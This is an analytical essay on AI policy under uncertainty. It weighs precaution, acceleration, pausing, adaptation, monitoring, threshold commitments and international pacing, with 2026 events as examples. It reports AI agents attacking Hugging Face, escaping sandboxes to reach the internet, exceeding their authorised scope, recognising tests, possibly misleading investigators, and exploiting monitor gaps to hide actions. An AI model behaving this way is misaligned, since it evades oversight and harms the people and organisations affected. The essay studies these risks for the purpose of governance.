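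Policymakers may also have to make decisions about AI before they have strong evidence. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned review, called this an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the harm if AI abilities improve suddenly. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), added that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Collingridge's dilemma would remain even if the evidence arrived on time, because people would already depend on the technology by then.

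Developers and governments have tried to escape the evidence dilemma by agreeing in advance which evidence will trigger which measures. This is a sensible way to avoid unnecessary protections, but it works only if tests can find the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise more often when they are being tested. Better ways of seeing inside a model would make the triggers more dependable.

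The precautionary principle is a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would block an activity until its backers prove it safe. No developer could prove a frontier model safe today, so a strong version would amount to a ban.

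The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects, but also denies them a treatment that might have helped. If regulators must avoid every unproven risk, they can neither approve the drug nor block it. Sunstein thinks the principle only seems useful because people notice some risks and overlook others.

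This is a strong objection to "better safe than sorry" as a slogan about AI, since AI might speed up medical research. It is weaker against the milder version, which already requires a measure to be worth its cost. Sunstein himself accepts that when regulators can't assign probabilities and some outcomes would be catastrophic, they may reasonably choose the policy with the least bad worst case. In the decision table that policy is restriction, so it matters a lot whether the worst case for AI is a damaging accident or something from which nobody recovers.

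### Amodei's case for taking both seriously

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei writes that most people underestimate both how good and how bad powerful AI could be. To support his case for the benefits, he estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. Scientists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks a much larger number of able researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He accepts that cells grow at their own speed and that trials on people take years.

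In his essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei argues that training produces strange behaviours nobody intended, that some of them will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable system this could be disastrous. He rejects both the idea that AI will harmlessly do as it is told and the stronger claim that it will inevitably seek power. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to how he treats the power-seeking argument. Amodei calls the idea that an AI would relentlessly pursue a single goal a hidden assumption, while the commenter considers it a carefully argued conclusion. Amodei's more modest claim doesn't depend on which of them is right.

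Amodei also argues for giving the dangers more attention, because companies will pursue most of the benefits anyway to make money, while the size of the risks depends on what people choose to do. This is a good argument even for an optimist, since it concerns where extra effort makes the most difference. But it is incomplete, because some benefits need preparation too. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation.

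The obvious worry is that he sells the product. Quartz described his essay on dangers as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". An account in which AI is enormously valuable, and dangerous in ways a careful company can manage, suits Anthropic well. This conflict of interest doesn't make any of his premises false, but it is a reason to look for support from people with no stake in the company.

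Amodei's recommendations have also changed quickly. In January 2026 he wanted limited rules while people gathered evidence. By the time of the policy essay, he wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In September he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had written in January that stronger evidence should lead to stronger rules, so these changes are not necessarily inconsistent.

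### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity as a "normal" technology, though it transformed industry. That transformation took decades, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before they benefited from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in risky uses such as medicine, where organisations are slow to adopt what they can't check. If so, societies will have time to notice problems and correct them.

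They also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, so they reject policies that depend on such an estimate. They prefer resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering from it whatever the cause. They warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

Much of this is compatible with preparing for both outcomes. The two sides also work together, since Kapoor was in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Narayanan was a senior adviser. They differ on how much warning to expect, and the Hugging Face attack poses a problem for the "normal technology" view on this point. Most of the agents ran on a model that no customer had adopted, so slow adoption gave no protection against them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better ordinary security would have stopped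 those agents. Their argument is strong for harms that require AI to spread through the economy, such as mass unemployment, but weaker for harms that one developer's systems could cause by themselves.

### Stopping development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think preparation is hopeless at present. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that developers grow AI systems and don't choose what goes on inside them. Training rewards certain behaviour, but a system may end up with goals only loosely related to that behaviour. Evolution, for instance, favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people, with goals even slightly different from the intended ones, would take the resources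 people need to live. Since nobody would survive to correct the mistake, they want an international agreement to stop the development of such an AI.

Some people are nearly certain that an AI system's goals will be fatal, which seems odd at first if nobody can tell what those goals will be. They can answer that a person who can't predict the winning lottery numbers can still be confident that her own ticket will lose. On their view, goals that leave room for human beings are a tiny share of all possible goals.

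That answer works only if training comes close to drawing goals at random. Amodei replies that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, and that further training then selects among them. Neither side can settle this by looking inside a frontier model, so near-certainty seems unjustified. But their policy of restriction doesn't depend on near-certainty. In the 10,000-point version of the table, restriction was the best option even at a risk of under 1%, if preparation didn't help.

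So the important disagreements are over whether preparation can reduce the risk of catastrophe and whether a ban would hold. On those numbers, even a ban that failed half the time, with the full catastrophe following whenever it failed, would be better than pursuing only the benefits if the risk of catastrophe were above about 1.6%. But this assumes that a failed ban leaves people no worse off than no ban, which might not be true if only careful developers obeyed it.

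### Going faster

Accelerationists think delay is the greater danger. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom it could have saved. This claim deserves to be taken literally. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. Excessive caution has also done harm before, and Amodei himself lists nuclear power among the technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear.

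Six million is about 0.07% of the people now alive. If we count only the lives of these people, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.07 percentage points. An accelerationist can answer that the delay might not lower that chance at all, and might raise it by letting a less careful developer take the lead. That is the better argument, but nobody has good evidence on how large either effect would be.

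Governments often cite rivalry as a reason for speed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Rivalry is a serious objection to one country restricting itself, because that country could lose the benefits and still suffer the harms of a system built elsewhere. But it is not a good reason to reject preparations that don't slow anyone down much, and even the winner of the race would own a system whose behaviour in new situations it couldn't predict.

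### Harms that are already here

Other critics object to the whole debate over whether AI will bring a wonderful or terrible future. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter ignored harms already under way, such as exploited workers, data taken without permission and power collecting in a few companies. They argued that talk of hypothetical superhuman AI makes AI products sound more impressive and draws attention away from the companies that make and sell them.

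Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. People therefore seem able to take catastrophic risk more seriously without losing concern for immediate harms.

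The critics have a better case about legislators' time and researchers' budgets, which are more limited. The first *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues left those subjects out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because a United Nations panel was to cover wider concerns. There are sensible reasons for dividing the work this way, but someone denied a loan because of a biased model might still not know who is working on that problem.

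The decision table has a related fault. It gives society a single payoff, so one person's new treatment can cancel out another's lost job. Present harms also occur whichever future arrives. Two preparations that do equally well in the table may therefore differ in value. Secret tests for catastrophic misuse protect people only if someone attempts such misuse, whereas a duty to investigate and report AI failures could help next year's loan applicants as well as people facing much worse harms.

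## What does preparing for both involve in practice?

A measure is robust if it works acceptably well in each of several possible futures. A hospital's backup generator, for example, is useful whether a power cut comes from a storm, a software fault or an attack by AI agents, and it doesn't stop the hospital from using AI to read scans. Few measures are as robust as a generator, so before paying for another measure, it makes sense to ask which outcome it prepares for, what it costs, what evidence there is that it works and how it could fail.

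### Learning what models are doing

Interpretability research helps developers prepare for both good and bad outcomes, because a developer who understands a model can fix its faults and also trust it with more work. Developers have started to use it in everyday security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that begins with classifiers reading a model's activations at every token, much as a probe does. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, responders saw agents using an improvised message board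 and let the run continue.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A large developer can afford that, but a competitor that skips the monitoring saves the money.

The monitoring could also miss things. In October, METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

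Incident reporting is much cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments set up reporting systems and protect whistleblowers. One model is aviation, where American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. Regulators generally don't penalise pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake.

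AI incidents are harder to report because victims may not know that AI was involved. A company that loses money to a fraudulent email may never learn that a model wrote it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations presumably had not known about it. These warnings help the organisations that receive them, but not others with the same weakness. A shared register could warn both groups. It would need to keep technical details confidential until organisations had fixed the flaw, because attackers could use them.

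### Limiting damage whatever its cause

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish two ways to reduce harm from AI. Developers and governments can change what models are able to do and who gets them, or everyone else can adapt to the models that exist. The same distinction appears in climate policy, between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

Adaptation can reduce harm at three points. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs and sell them abroad. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff addresses private. It can make success less likely by training its staff and letting only a few of them open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a theft by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. None of these steps requires anyone to understand the model, and if each one halves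 the expected harm that remains, an eighth of it is left.

Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to train capable models, controlling them all gets less practical. Adaptation also preserves benefits that restricting a model can remove. For example, removing virology from a model may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders medical students. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples of adaptation only as illustrations, so evidence of how well each one works has to come from other sources.

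Security patching has plenty of evidence behind it, but a recent case shows where it tends to fail. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much of the software that runs websites. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's machines. Brotli's maintainers had already fixed it in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so everyone using the released version stayed exposed for months. AI can find flaws faster than people can, but maintainers still have to release each fix and users still have to install it.

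Defensive software can also cause damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals had to cancel appointments and airlines had to cancel flights. This is a reason to have backups that don't depend on the same software. Suppose a hospital's records system fails on one day in 100, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. If half of the main system's failures come from a fault that also disables the backup, both are down on about one day in 200.

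Screening DNA orders protects against a narrower danger. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy the DNA, and many suppliers compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. The burden on honest researchers is small, mostly an occasional delay. But in a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

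A few careless suppliers can make the others' screening ineffective. If ten companies each independently stop nine out of ten dangerous orders, someone who tries all ten companies still has about a 65% chance of getting an order filled. Screening therefore needs to cover every supplier, and suppliers should tell one another about orders they refuse.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made a general principle out of measures like these. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technology in general but favouring technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. The idea has had some practical effect. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin for its podcast, reported that the incubator Entrepreneur First had started a programme for founders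 of defensive companies.

The post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that this depends on builders continuing to choose defensive projects, and on other people continuing to reward them with approval, possibly for generations. It argues that incentives usually shape culture more than culture shapes incentives. That seems right, and it suggests that public money or legal duties should support defensive work that customers won't pay for. It can also be hard to tell whether work is defensive. OpenAI found the Brotli flaw while testing its own defences, and an attacker could have used the same skill to break in.

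### Getting the benefits to people

Preparing for a good outcome mostly means getting useful AI to people and compensating those who lose out because of it. Breast screening is a good example. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, with a system in which AI decided which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms hardly increased.

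Nobody had to explain the network to get this result. Trials take years and money, and their results may not carry over if a hospital buys different scanners or the developer retrains the model. More trials would still be a good use of public funds, because they speed up the adoption of tools that work and expose the ones that don't.

Public access is cheaper to provide but harder to assess. An executive order of 29 September 2026 rebuilt the US government's America.gov website around an AI chatbot that helps people find federal services, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The chatbot could help someone who doesn't know which form she needs. But if it wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may never apply, and officials would then have no refusal to review and correct. Counting the people the chatbot helped wouldn't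 reveal such errors, so the government would have to check a sample of its answers.

Support for displaced workers has a longer record. Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme that retrains people who lose jobs to foreign competition, making use of differences in how readily officials approve applications. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although by the end they no longer earned more per year. Similar support would probably help people who lose jobs to AI. It would do little for young people in exposed occupations whom companies never hired, because they have no lost job to claim for. Subsidising first jobs would reach them, though some of the money would go to employers who would have hired them anyway.

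Bernardi and colleagues warn that a sudden disruption of the labour market could cause political instability that would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. A government can design a support scheme now and spend very little on it unless unemployment rises.

### Promises to stop at a threshold

A threshold commitment is a promise to take a stated step, such as pausing training, when tests show that a model has reached a stated level of ability or risk. It requires little action until a model reaches that level, so it appeals to people who disagree about how likely that is. In 2026, the conditions for several of these promises were met.

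According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pause development when a model reached "Critical" cybersecurity risk. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached that level. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune reports that the company had never paused any part of its development over safety until then. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause did not cover all research, training or products. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and confirmed that it met the Critical threshold.

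The commitment seems to have had some effect. OpenAI isolated its research systems better and extended its monitoring, and in mid-August many of its Astra workloads were still waiting for safer environments. But the Hugging Face attack had given the company a second reason to take these steps, so nobody can tell how much the commitment contributed. OpenAI also wrote the rule, judged whether Astra had met it and decided when the new safeguards were good enough.

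OpenAI's September pause was a response to an incident rather than to a threshold being crossed. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. This is good evidence that a short pause can be worthwhile if people use it to look for problems, but weaker evidence that the problems are gone, because OpenAI can't know how many flaws the search missed.

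Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a flagship release is expensive, so the decision suggests that OpenAI took the results seriously. But cancelling a public release doesn't remove the risk from using a model inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

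Anthropic had already shown the main weakness of such promises, which is that a company can withdraw them when they become hard to keep. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A made-up example illustrates a serious argument on Anthropic's side. Two developers each get 3 points if both pause and 1 if neither does. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A developer that promises to pause alone accepts a score of 0. A promise to pause only if the other does too avoids this, but it works only if each can check what the other is doing.

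### Pacing by agreement

After the Hugging Face attack, several leading safety experts signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps in that direction, and two government initiatives followed within weeks. By early December 2026 they had got this far:

| Effort | What it called for or promised | Position in early December 2026 |
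|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Countries coordinate the pace of development | No agreed limit on pace |
| Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry, global cooperation | Evaluators at work in Anthropic, a first phase announced at OpenAI, and no public agreement between companies on pace |
| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Target dates from 31 December to 31 January |
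| US–China dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | A spoken understanding on military AI, and "joint guardrails" without details |

Six companies signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The audit reports go to a committee of each company's own board. The accord doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry.

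On 3 December the signatories met officials and accepted a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it promised. However, hiring an auditor is an easy requirement to meet, and none of these milestones would slow any company down.

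The United States and China announced their dialogue in late September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

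Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media account, says Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced the "joint guardrails", again without details, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

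Even vague talks are a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But three days before the meeting, the US tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent still describes an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

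The incident channel may be the most useful part so far. It costs almost nothing, requires little trust between the two sides, and could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But a government can report only what it knows, so the channel depends on companies' monitoring and reporting at home. In July, OpenAI's agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI connected the attack to itself. Until then, Washington and Beijing would have had nothing to share about it through such a channel.

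Some people want to go much further. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI, and that Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But Trump told the Shenzhen summit's host forum that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

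### Open weights and a few supervised firms

Some measures, most clearly publishing a model's weights, help in one future and do harm in another. Bernardi and colleagues list benefits including more innovation, less concentrated power and outside scrutiny. Much of the independent checking of claims about readable neurons, for example, was possible only because companies had published weights. If models turn out to be manageable, openness spreads the gains widely. But anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back, which is dangerous if the model can do serious damage. People have already used open models to make sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent.

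Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could use frontier models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Whether they have enough time depends largely on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Suppose defenders need eight months to find a class of flaws, release the fixes and get people to install them. Release alone can take more than four months, as it did for the Brotli correction. If open models catch up after a year, the defenders finish four months ahead. If open models catch up after four months, attackers have four months to exploit flaws that remain unpatched.

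Preparing for both outcomes favours deciding model by model whether to publish the weights. A developer could release a model to a few users first, give defenders access, and publish the weights only after testers have tried and failed to make it dangerous by retraining it for harmful tasks. But this delay means small companies and poorer countries wait longer for tools they could run themselves, including defensive ones.

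Concentrating development in a few supervised firms has roughly the opposite strengths. Suppose each developer of frontier models has a 1% chance per year of causing a terrible accident. With 20 developers, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 18%. With three, it is about 3%, and inspectors can watch three companies much more closely than 20. If the main danger is a careless or malicious developer, concentration looks worth its drawbacks.

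Limiting development to three companies looks much worse if the main danger is what those companies, or a government that controls them, might do with their power. The accident figures don't include that risk. They also depend on the favoured firms being as careful as anyone else, but the Hugging Face attack came from one of the best-funded developers in the world. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies, has warned that they might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors. A government could keep more options open by supervising every firm that trains the most capable models, without limiting their number in advance.

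### Leaving the work to better AI

One argument for delaying this work is that, if AI keeps improving, a system available in a few years might design better treaties, find more software flaws and do interpretability research faster than any human team. A two-year research project started today would be a waste if an AI could do it in a month next year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take this objection seriously. They ask which problems people could leave to aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans that does what people intend, if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. Some problems can't wait because they arise before such a system exists. Attacks by AI agents, for example, have already happened. Other problems become harder to solve later. Two countries may agree to share the gains from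 AI while neither knows which will come out ahead, but the eventual winner has much less reason to sign. Early decisions also set precedents, and some preparations, such as building a factory or passing a law, involve delays that intelligence can't remove.

The objection holds for some tasks. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and relying on them is reasonable where people can check the result. If an agent reports a flaw in Brotli, an engineer can reproduce it. Relying on models is less reasonable for judging whether a model is trustworthy. The Hugging Face investigators, for instance, couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them about the transcripts it read for them. A more capable model would read faster and make fewer mistakes, but if it tried to mislead them, it would also be more likely to succeed. People need an independent way to check such a model before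 they rely on it to check others, so at least that part of interpretability research has to come first.
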